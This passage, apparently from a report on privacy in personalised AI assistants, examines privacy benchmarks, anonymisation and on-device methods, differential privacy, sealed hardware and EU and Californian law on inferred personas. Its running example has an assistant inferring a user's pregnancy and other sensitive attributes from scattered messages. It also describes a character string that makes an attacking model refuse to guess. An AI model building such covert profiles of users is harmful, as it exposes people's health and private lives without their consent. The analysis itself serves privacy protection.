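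The criticism applies to the newer tests to different degrees. It applies least to PrivacyBench, which judges whether an information flow is acceptable by whom the person had confided in, and which also penalises assistants that keep a secret from someone entitled to know. CIMemories likewise counts withholding as a failure, but its norms are GPT-5's impressions of three types of consumer. *It Takes Two* defines permitted information as the minimum that a task requires, which is data minimisation.

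The criticism applies most to InferPriv, which counts any unnecessary clue to a sensitive attribute as a violation, whether the reader is a friend arranging dinner or a colleague arranging a work trip. Under contextual integrity, whether the clue is a violation could depend on that difference.

None of this matters much for blatant errors, such as sending a divorce case number to a benefits coordinator, which is wrong on any plausible view of the norms. But CIMemories left out every combination on which its three consumers disagreed or GPT-5 was unsure, which was about 56 of the 147 attributes in a typical task. A low violation rate therefore shows only that a model avoids obvious mistakes, not whether it can handle the disputed cases in which a theory of norms is most useful.

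The tests also don't check whether the assistant may hold the information at all, so a model could pass all of them while using an unrestricted persona that the provider should never have built.

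## Which technical measures limit profiling, and what do they cost?

Technical measures can also act before an assistant uses a persona, by limiting what the provider receives, what a trained model retains or what the system writes down. They protect different things from different people:

| Measure | What it protects | From whom | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting messages before sending them | Details that the request doesn't need | The provider, and anyone who later obtains the messages | The subject of the request |
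| Keeping the profile on the user's device | The stored profile | The provider | Every question the user sends |
| Adding noise during training | One user's contribution to a shared model | People who use or examine the finished model | Everything the provider already holds |
| Training on users' devices | The text used for training | The provider | Messages sent to get an answer |
| Processing messages in sealed hardware | Messages and memories on the server | The provider's staff, and intruders | Whatever the sealed program infers and uses |
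| Restricting the persona | Facts that don't belong in it | Anyone who reads or uses the persona | The conversations behind it |

### Rewriting messages before sending them

Dash and colleagues, who audited ChatGPT's memories, also built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

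Over 94% of the rewritten messages reportedly prevented attribution, but the test was easier than that suggests. GPT-4o compared about 36 messages with their rewrites and chose which of the two was less personal. It chose the rewrite 94.4% of the time for one version of the tool and 100% for another. A rewrite could be less personal than the original and still reveal a lot about the sender.

The researchers judged that 87% of the first version's rewrites and 91% of the second's were still useful. Results were less favourable on an automatic measure of how similar ChatGPT's answers to the rewrites were to its original answers, where 1 means identical in meaning. The first version scored 0.57 and the second 0.63, compared with 0.79 when ChatGPT was given the original wording without the earlier conversation.

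The rewrites of the woman's question to ChatGPT about whether she might have diabetes show both outcomes. One version of the tool changed the question to whether "someone" with her symptoms and blood-sugar reading could have diabetes, which a model can answer. The other left out the symptoms, so a model would have nothing to base an answer on. Even the good rewrite would reach the provider from her account, so the provider could guess that she was asking about herself. Marta's question about the medicine and coffee was already impersonal, so the tool would have changed almost nothing.

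Yan and colleagues developed TRACE, one of two other methods that target the clues behind an inference. One model acts as the attacker, guessing an attribute and explaining how it did so, and another rewrites the words that revealed it. The two repeat this several times. On invented comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to between 27% and 28%, depending on which model did the rewriting. Text from the better rewriting model scored about 87 out of 100 for usefulness. GPT-4 was still 56% accurate on text processed by a commercial Microsoft tool that only masks identifying details.

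*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes IntentAnony, which identifies a text's purpose, keeps the personal details that serve it, and removes or blurs other clues. Attack accuracy fell from 65% to 35% on one collection of Reddit-style texts and from 61% to 41% on another, with a usefulness score of 0.92 out of 1 on both. An older rewriting method reduced accuracy to 37% and 33%, but its usefulness scores were 0.79 and 0.72. IntentAnony's main advantage is therefore that it damages the text less, although the usefulness score partly counts how many of the original words remain, which favours light editing.

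Both methods hide some attributes much better than others. The attackers and texts differed, so only the changes within each method are comparable:

| Attribute | Guessed correctly before and after TRACE | Guessed correctly before and after IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% → 7% | 59% → 10% |
| Occupation | 51% → 17% | 57% → 20% |
| Gender | 79% → 53% | 89% → 73% |
| Income | 51% → 41% | 74% → 75% |

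TRACE hid gender fairly well, since a 53% success rate at guessing it is close to chance. Neither method did much to hide income. The tests didn't include health, sexuality or politics.

Yan and colleagues can reduce accuracy further by adding a string of characters that makes the attacking model refuse to guess. Rewriting and the string together brought accuracy below 5% on several open models, or to 13–16% if the attacker guesses at random after a refusal. To find the string, they needed the attacking model's token probabilities, which they didn't have for GPT-4o or Gemini. A provider that wanted to write a persona could also delete the string.

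Rewriting works best when the revealing detail is incidental, such as the name of a town in a request to fix some code. Marta's requests are about the revealing details themselves, so a tool could not remove the medicine, the lost income or the second bedroom without making the answers useless. A tool that checks one message at a time would also be unlikely to warn her, because no single message reveals much.

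Attribution Shield rewrites each message in less than half a second, but it uses models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are too large for most phones. A user might therefore have to send the original message to a second company to hide it from the first.

### Keeping the profile on the user's device

A small model on a phone or laptop can use a profile without sending it anywhere, but it writes worse answers than a large model on a server. Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, describes P³, a method that combines the two:

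1. The server's model receives only the question and drafts the next ten tokens of an answer.
2. The local model, which also has relevant parts of the profile, checks each token in order. It accepts a token if its own probability for that token is at least 5% of its probability for the token it considers most likely.
3. At the first token that fails, the local model substitutes its own favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
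4. The server's model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

For example, if the local model gives its most likely token a probability of 40%, it accepts any drafted token to which it gives at least 2%. It therefore replaces a drafted token only when that token fits the user badly. In tests, the local model supplied about 9% of the tokens in the finished answers.

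Salemi measured the quality of the answers and how much the server learned. For the privacy test, GPT-4.2 received one question and its answer, and tried to pick the user's occupation, religion, political leaning or another attribute from five options. These are the results with models from the Qwen family:

| Arrangement | Answer quality (0–1) | Attribute guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Local model with the profile, nothing sent | 0.395 | 20% (chance) |
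| Server model with the question only | 0.424 | 55% |
| P³ | 0.462 | 58.5% |
| Server model with the profile | 0.492 | 100% |

P³ achieved about 94% of the quality obtained by sharing the profile. The attacker guessed correctly for only seven more of the 200 users than with the question alone, a difference of 3.5 percentage points that could be chance. The attacker's 100% accuracy when given the profile is less informative, because the researchers had taken each attribute from that profile.

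The 55% is the larger problem because most of what the attacker learned came from the question itself, and paraphrasing the question made little difference. The test also covered only one exchange, while a provider receives hundreds from the same account. P³ would keep Marta's saved profile on her phone, but the provider would still receive her questions about the medicine, the budget and the flats, and could build its own persona from them.

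The corrections can also reveal private information. P³ removes phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers before returning text to the server, and users can add their own words to the filter. But unless Marta had added "pregnant", the local model could insert that word into an answer, which would then be sent to the provider.

P³ took 23.6 seconds on average to produce an answer, about five of them on the user's side. Getting similar quality entirely on the device would require a model that uses 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. P³ also can't yet work with commercial models such as GPT and Gemini, because their providers don't let an outside program correct an answer halfway through and have the model continue from there.

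A profile on a phone also needs protection from other software. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduces an isolated vault for an assistant's data, which may include a map of connections across a person's emails, messages and calendar. Google designed the vault to protect the data even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. The vault doesn't limit what the assistant infers from that map or includes in the messages it writes.

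### Adding noise during training

A model trained on personas or conversations may later reproduce parts of them. Differential privacy limits this risk by making the finished model almost the same whether or not any one person's data were in the training set. To do this, developers cap how much each contribution can change the model at each training step and add random noise.

Let D be the training data, and let D′ be the same data without anything from one user. A training procedure M has user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

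Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which tends to make the model worse. The term δ allows a small departure from the guarantee, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

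Leaving δ aside, e^ε is the most that the finished model can change anyone's odds about whether a user's data were included. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that Marta's conversations were in the training data or not:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability after examining the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
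| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee alone rules out very little. The budgets also add up, so if a provider trains eight models on Marta's conversations, each with ε = 1, the combined limit is again 2,981.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one contribution. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) distinguishes protecting a single example from protecting everything one user contributed, and recommends at least user-level protection whenever possible. If ε = 1 applied to each message separately, the limit for Marta's five messages together would be e⁵, or about 148, instead of 2.7. Even user-level protection may cover only what she wrote herself. If her partner mentions her to the same assistant, those messages count as his contribution.

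Published privacy guarantees can be narrower than they sound. VaultGemma is a Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people, so someone whose writing fills many sequences has weaker protection. The paper also notes that this kind of training needs very large batches of data to produce a useful model, and its title points to another drawback, hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods.

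The kind of persona training that Jin and colleagues tested worked better with a little data from each of many users, so limiting each user's contribution suits it.

Differential privacy cannot hide a persona from the provider that uses it, because a persona is useful only if it depends on the person it describes. Suppose a system wrote each persona with differential privacy at ε = 1, so that replacing all of Marta's messages with another user's could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. If the system wrote "probably pregnant" for 2% of users who gave no sign of pregnancy, it could write it for Marta at most 5.4% of the time, which would make the persona nearly worthless. As Salemi points out, differential privacy protects data that people contribute to training, but the risk here comes from a profile that the model receives when it answers.

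### Training on users' devices

In federated training, each device adjusts a copy of the model using its own user's data and sends only the changes to the provider, which combines them. The conversations stay on the devices, but the changes can still reveal something about them, so developers may add differential privacy.

Federated training would protect Marta's messages well if her assistant ran entirely on her phone. But the large assistants run on servers, so the provider already receives her messages to answer them. It would then protect only data the provider doesn't otherwise collect, such as a private profile or her corrections to a draft before she sends it.

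### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a server that can process data while hiding it from the rest of the machine. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it lets one party run a chip while another secures it. For example, Google Cloud now runs part of Apple's private AI service on Intel and Nvidia chips with this feature.

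According to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, such a system must ensure that nobody can copy the data off the machine, that the software is exactly what the user expects, and that the user's device receives mathematical proof of the system's state. Users need this proof, called attestation, because they can't inspect the server themselves.

Meta uses sealed hardware for private chats with its assistant. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a design that hides messages from the server's operating system and from Meta's administrators. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, adds that the processing is stateless, meaning the system doesn't carry information from one request to the next. A provider that doesn't read or keep conversations can't build a lasting persona from them.

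Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a lasting memory inside Google's sealed system that works across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this memory was still at the planning stage in September. If it works as intended, sealing would prevent Google's staff from reading Marta's persona, but it wouldn't limit what the assistant infers about her or how it uses those inferences. A program inside the system could still infer that she is pregnant and use this in an answer about a promotion.

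If providers published their software, attestation could let outsiders check that the sealed program saves only response preferences. It helps less when a language model decides what to save, because proof of which model is running doesn't show what the model will infer.

The hardware can also fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised the privacy of Meta's system. The auditors found them before the launch, and Meta has fixed them. Another auditor found that the timing of traffic in Google's system could "unmask" users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise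 of TEEs*, question whether sealed servers solve the problem and are less worried about AI that runs entirely on a device.

Barczentewicz identifies two other drawbacks and thinks both are worth accepting. Personalised advertising becomes harder, which hurts the provider but arguably benefits users. Human review of flagged conversations also becomes harder, which is a more serious loss because a sealed assistant would have a weaker basis for alerting a parent or the police. It could still show a helpline banner, which requires no reviewer.

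### Limiting the persona to response preferences

The most direct measure is to record less about users. Jin and colleagues instructed a model to list response preferences. A provider could enforce that limit by having the model choose from a fixed set of lengths, tones and formats. The model could then record "short answers" but not "menus suitable for pregnancy". Users would lose some convenience, since the assistant wouldn't remember an allergy unless they chose to save it.

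This works only if response preferences don't themselves reveal sensitive attributes. There is little direct evidence on that, but a simple bound shows which preferences could. For any attribute A and preference B,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

In Jin and colleagues' sample, 84.5% of users preferred a serious tone, so learning that someone has this preference can multiply the probability of any attribute by at most 1/0.845, or 1.18. If 2% of users have a certain illness, the probability that this person has it rises to at most 2.4%. Learning that someone prefers a casual tone, as only 4.9% did, could raise it to 41%, but only if everyone with the illness preferred that tone. Rare preferences and unusual combinations of common ones might therefore reveal more than a single common preference can, so a menu should offer a few widely used options.

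The actual associations are probably much weaker than these limits. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that predictions of how people rated AI answers became less accurate when demographic information was added. If demographics don't help predict people's preferences, those preferences probably reveal little about their demographics. But this evidence is indirect, because the study didn't try to infer attributes from preferences. It also concerned demographics rather than health or politics.

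A system may also guess a user's attributes whether or not the evidence supports them. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) gives a model two answers to a question and asks it to describe a user who would prefer one of them. Each description states an attribute of the user as well as the preference. The researchers asked for broad traits such as interests and personality, and avoided protected attributes such as race to curb stereotyping. Their method shows how easily a developer can turn a single choice between answers into a description of a person, though it doesn't establish that such descriptions are right.

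Asking users what they prefer avoids having to infer it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people's general priorities revealed little about how much they cared about answer length, and suggested testing direct questions about length and other visible features. Marta has already given this kind of information by asking for shorter answers.

### Expiry dates and user controls

Putting an expiry date on stored information other than response preferences limits how much a system can combine. Marta's four clues are spread over about ten weeks. If each expired after 30 days, the system would hold at most two at a time. With the illustrative likelihood ratios used earlier, its estimate of the probability that she is pregnant would never exceed 43%, compared with 82% if it kept all four. But some clues would have expired by August, when she asked about a painkiller and they might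 have helped.

A limit on how long the system keeps facts fails if the system saves its conclusions with new dates. If it recorded "possibly pregnant" in May and treated that as a new fact, the earlier clues would still influence the profile after the system had deleted them. An inferred entry should therefore expire when the first of its supporting facts does. Lasting needs, such as an allergy, could remain if the user asks.

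Users should also be able to see and correct what the system stores about them. Each entry should show its date, the messages it came from and what it is used for. But if Marta deletes the entry "probably pregnant" and her messages remain, the system can infer it again. The provider could store an instruction not to make that inference, but the instruction would also suggest that she might be pregnant. Blocking a whole category, such as health, reveals less about her.

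Controls also protect only people who use them. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had asked ChatGPT to update its memory at least once, though others may have edited entries in their settings. Restrictive defaults would protect people who don't use the controls, and users who wanted a fuller memory could still turn it on.

When each use of their data has a separate setting, users give up less by refusing one. In November 2026, Google began letting Gemini users keep their chat history without allowing Google to train on it (Bonggolto, 2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) proposes going further, with a memory that users control, can move between assistants, and can share selectively by role, consent and purpose. This would fit contextual integrity well, because Marta could let a pharmacy's assistant use her list of medicines and keep it from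 a letting agent's. But a single record of her whole life would do more damage if someone stole it or persuaded her to share all of it. Dividing the memory by area of life would reduce that risk.

None of these limits on the persona stop a provider that keeps years of chats from writing an unrestricted one at any time, even if the current persona contains only "prefers short answers". To prevent this, the provider would have to delete old conversations or encrypt them so that only the user's device can open them. Deletion would remove the user's searchable history, and encryption would make users wait for their own device to search it.

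## What does the law require of a provider that infers personas?

European Union law would often prohibit a provider from writing an unrestricted persona without the user's explicit consent. American law mostly allows such personas, though some states let users find out what a company has inferred about them. Under both EU and California law, a guess about a person can itself be personal information.

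### What the GDPR counts as profiling

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. The inference that Marta is "probably pregnant" is therefore her personal data, even if it is wrong.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, behaviour or personal preferences. Because the list includes preferences, a persona that contains only "prefers short answers" is also profiling. Any persona must meet these conditions:

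- **Legal basis.** The provider needs one of six grounds for using the data. The three that matter most here are the user's consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and the provider's legitimate interests.
- **Purpose limitation.** It must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.
- **Data minimisation.** It may use only the data that the purpose requires.
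- **Accuracy.** It must keep the data correct and up to date.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that an assistant's memory is easier to regulate than a trained model. Memories are usually stored much like records in an ordinary customer database, so the provider can find, correct and delete them. It can't easily do this with something a model learned in training. The paper also shows how an inference can create an accuracy problem. In its example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the memory system concludes that the user is no longer allergic.

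The accuracy requirement is harder to apply to a guess that is labelled as a guess. A provider could argue that "probably pregnant" correctly records its estimate even if Marta is not pregnant. Marta could ask for a correction, but she would then have to tell the provider whether she is pregnant, which she had kept private.

### The compatibility test

When a provider wants to use data for a new purpose, and neither the user's consent nor a specific law covers it, Article 6(4) lists five things the provider must consider. They overlap a good deal with contextual integrity:

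| Factor in Article 6(4) | Closest part of contextual integrity | Marta's unrestricted persona |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Use, and the purposes of the context | Weak, since she wanted four separate tasks done |
| Context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company | Context, sender and recipient | She was asking for help, not describing herself |
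| Nature of the data | Information type | Includes health |
| Possible consequences for the people concerned | The interests of those affected | Unwanted exposure, or unsuitable answers if the guess is wrong |
| Safeguards, such as encryption | Part of the transmission principle | Depends on the provider |

The persona would probably fail this test, while a list of response preferences would probably pass. So far the law and the theory agree.

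Contextual integrity starts from the norms people already hold, whereas the GDPR starts from the purpose the company declared when it collected the data. If the provider announces from the outset that it uses conversations for personalisation, writing a persona isn't a new purpose and the compatibility test doesn't apply. Nissenbaum found this weakness in privacy codes that let companies choose their own purposes. The GDPR limits the problem by requiring each purpose to be specific and to have a legal basis. A purpose such as "improving our services" is arguably too vague to meet the first requirement.

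The GDPR and Nissenbaum's theory also differ on research. The GDPR presumes that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards. Nissenbaum's theory has no such presumption, so an evaluator would still have to ask whether people who chatted with an assistant would accept researchers writing personas of them.

### Data that reveal sensitive attributes indirectly

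Article 9 prohibits using special-category data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a commercial assistant, the most relevant exception is explicit consent. Legitimate interest and necessity for a contract are not exceptions, so a provider that relies on either for ordinary data still needs one of these exceptions for special-category data.

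The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission put declarations online. A declaration could name the person's spouse or partner, and readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing such details counts as processing special-category data.

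The later case *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024) is closer to Marta's. The Court held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else. Marta only asked about an anti-nausea medicine, but her question suggests much the same thing as an order would.

Under these rulings, a company entitled to hold a fact is not automatically entitled to whatever it can infer from it. Nissenbaum argued that the norms for information about pregnancy should restrict what a shop does with purchase records, and the Court likewise gave data that reveal a protected fact the same protection as the fact itself. The Court has also held, in a case against Meta (C-252/21, July 2023), that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company set out to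 find it. A provider therefore can't defend a persona by saying that it inferred a pregnancy wrongly or unintentionally.

The rule's breadth is a problem. In the Meta case, the Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Few people could use an assistant for a year without mentioning their health, politics or beliefs. Taken literally, the ruling could require explicit consent for almost any long chat history. Regulators have not enforced it that strictly, and it does little to protect Marta when providers routinely ignore it.

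A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reform package would have narrowed the rule to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, excluding most inferences. Brandstätter (2025), in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, reported that the final proposal dropped the change.

### What the Meta rulings mean for assistants

Case C-252/21 began when Germany's competition authority stopped Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites without the users' consent. The Court examined each legal basis Meta relied on.

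A company can rely on contractual necessity only if it could not provide the main service without the processing. The Court held that personalised content may be useful but isn't necessary if the company can offer an equivalent service without it. An assistant can answer Marta's questions without a persona, and temporary chats already work this way. Providers would have a stronger case with a product whose main function is to remember its user, such as an AI companion.

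A company that relies on legitimate interest must balance its interests against the user's, including what the user can reasonably expect. The Court held that people can't reasonably expect a free social network to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. The Court also doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was so extensive.

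That leaves consent, which must be freely given. Users must be able to refuse a particular use of their data without giving up the whole service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without that use. A single "I agree" covering answering, remembering, training and advertising would not meet that standard.

In the second case (C-446/21, October 2024), Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook showed him advertisements aimed at gay men, although he had not stated his orientation on his profile. The Court held that data minimisation prohibits a social network from combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains to target advertising, without limits on time or type of data. Schrems had mentioned his orientation at a public event, but the Court held that this did not permit Meta to use other data about his sexuality,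 from outside apps and websites, to personalise advertising.

Both cases concerned a social network with a lot of data from outside its own service, and the second concerned only advertising. A court might be more lenient with an assistant that uses a user's chats to improve that user's answers. But the second ruling applies fairly directly to a provider that uses years of memories to select advertisements, and it supports the kind of expiry date that would have kept Marta's four clues apart.

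### What users can demand

If Marta lived in the EU, she would have several rights against the provider:

| Right | What she could get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her data, including inferences the provider has stored | A guess that the model makes while answering, and doesn't store, leaves little to copy |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of a false entry | She may have to reveal the truth |
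| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of the persona in many cases | The provider can infer it again if it keeps the chats |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to profiling based on legitimate interest | The provider can refuse if it has compelling grounds, except for direct marketing |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from decisions made only by a machine | Covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

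Most uses of a persona, such as adopting a gentler tone, would fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Closing an adult's account because a model misclassified her as a child might fall within it. Calculating a score that the provider passes to someone else might too. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

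People subject to such decisions can also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, and citing trade secrets would not by itself justify a refusal to explain, because a regulator or court must be able to weigh those secrets against her rights.

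Marta's partner has the same rights over the line about his income. The GDPR also requires companies to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider would probably rely on that exception, since contacting everyone whom users mention would require more personal data. Marta's partner is therefore unlikely to learn that the line exists.

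### Training on personas

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. According to its December 2024 opinion on AI models (Opinion 28/2024), developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest to train a model on personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a July 2026 consultation draft, sets out the three conditions: the developer must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

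Necessity is the hardest condition for persona training to meet. Jin and colleagues got most of their improvement without personas, so a provider would struggle to show that it needed information about anyone's health or income to get the same result.

Opinion 28/2024 also addresses whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone's personal data could be extracted from it or obtained by querying it. If a developer trains a model unlawfully, regulators can order remedies, including deleting the model. But the opinion explicitly leaves out special-category data, automated decisions and the compatibility test, which are the parts of the law that matter most for an unrestricted persona.

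### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU technology law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments on AI rules took effect in July 2026, but those on data protection are still a proposal. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that the European Parliament should have its own in February. Negotiations on a final text can't start until Parliament has agreed its position.

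The member states want a new Article 88bis that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation" in its statement *AI*. It argues that companies could use decades of chats and posts without asking anyone, because the text would presume that the companies' interests prevail. Cornelißen (2026) is less alarmed in *Daten-Omnibus*, noting that companies often rely on legitimate interest already and would still have to balance it against users' interests. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities considered a similar clause in the Commission's proposal unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed that companies could use this basis.

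The article would probably matter more in practice than Cornelißen's reading suggests. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says in *Digital Regulation* that relying on legitimate interest for AI is often difficult today, even though regulators accept it in principle. A provision that names AI would give providers a better starting point in a dispute, even if the balancing test stayed the same.

Users might also find it harder to refuse. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The member states' version refers to the existing right in Article 21. Under that article, Marta would have to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the provider could try to override them.

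Sensitive attributes would keep most of their protection. The member states would exempt special-category data from the prohibition only when they enter an AI system incidentally, and companies would have to remove any they found. An earlier draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), states that the exemption should not cover sensitive data that people provide while using an AI system. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a similar limit for data collected through prompts. If the final law keeps this limit, a provider could more easily justify remembering that Marta is looking for a flat, but would still need her explicit consent to record that she is probably pregnant.

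Two other changes could affect personas. The first concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. Under the member states' position, such data would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. A provider might want to send personas without names to an outside company for training. Under the Court's existing test, people would not count as identifiable if identifying them would take that company disproportionate time, cost and labour. Lermen and colleagues' agent cheaply identified most of a group of forum users, so a detailed persona without a name should often still count as personal data.

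The second change concerns the right of access. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who use this right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could have affected the people who requested their ChatGPT histories for Dash and colleagues' audit. The June draft instead lets a company refuse if it can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. That would better protect such research, which is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what assistants store.

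The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member countries, is preparing guidelines that address assistants' memory. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, describes an August draft that lists as risks the indefinite retention of conversations and profiling across contexts. The draft also notes that a system may process personal data in its intermediate steps even if none appears in the user's message or the final answer. A persona can work this way, influencing an answer that never mentions it. The guidelines interpret an existing treaty, Convention 108+, and would not create new rights.

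### California and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, insurers and companies that work for them, so it usually doesn't cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In privacy cases, this often means that a company broke its own promises, so a provider can reduce its risk of FTC action by promising less.

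The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. As Loomba and Leong observe, the law can therefore regulate what a system infers about a user as well as what the user said.

In March 2022, the state's Attorney General issued an opinion that people can see inferences a business generated itself, if the business drew them from the kinds of information listed in the act and used them to create a profile. This applies whether the underlying facts came from the consumer, another company or public records. A business may withhold trade secrets, such as its algorithm, but it generally has to disclose the inference. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually give such opinions considerable weight.

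If Marta lived in Los Angeles, she could therefore ask the provider to show her the inference "probably pregnant" and correct it. Getting it deleted could be harder, because the act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from the consumer". That includes her messages but may not include the provider's inferences from them.

California also lets people limit how a business uses their sensitive information, including health information, but it exempts information that the business doesn't process to infer characteristics about them. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't process sensitive data for that purpose closely follows this exemption. The right is weaker than the EU rule because Marta has to exercise it, whereas the EU requires the provider to get her explicit consent first.

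The part of Californian law most like contextual integrity is a less well-known rule that limits how businesses use personal information. They may use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what consumers reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the type of information, its source, how clearly the business disclosed its plans and whether the involvement of other companies is apparent. A regulator could use this rule to argue that people who ask an assistant for help with a budget don't expect it to estimate whether they are pregnant. The studies of users' expectations would be useful evidence, although clear disclosure would count in the provider's favour.

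California's new rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, will add little protection for most users. They require notice, an explanation and often a way to opt out when technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit, education or healthcare. The rules would cover a landlord who used software to reject Marta because of an inferred pregnancy, but not an assistant that only wrote the persona. Earlier drafts included a right to opt out of some profiling for advertising, but the regulator removed it.

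Some other states have narrower laws that fit this case better. Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company derives from other data, including through machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it is necessary for a product or service the person requested. Marta asked for a comparison of flats, and inferring a pregnancy isn't necessary for that. A 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots restricts the sale and sharing of what users type and prohibits providers from using it to choose advertisements for other products. The Utah law comes close to making a therapist's norm of confidentiality a legal requirement, but it doesn't cover a general assistant that nobody would reasonably take for a therapist.

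### Enforcement

Regulators have acted against several chatbot providers, mostly over training, transparency and children's safety. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because it considered that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the decision is weak evidence of what the law requires. In 2025 the same authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, a companion chatbot, citing the lack of a legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and poor age checks.

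A South Korean case is the closest to persona training. Scatter Lab ran Science of Love, an app that analyzed people's relationships using private messages they uploaded. The company used billions of these messages to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a young woman. In April 2021 the country's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won (roughly $93,000). The company's privacy policy had mentioned developing new services, but the regulator found this too general for users to have expected their messages to be used this way. Some of the messages were written by users' partners, who had not agreed to any use of them.

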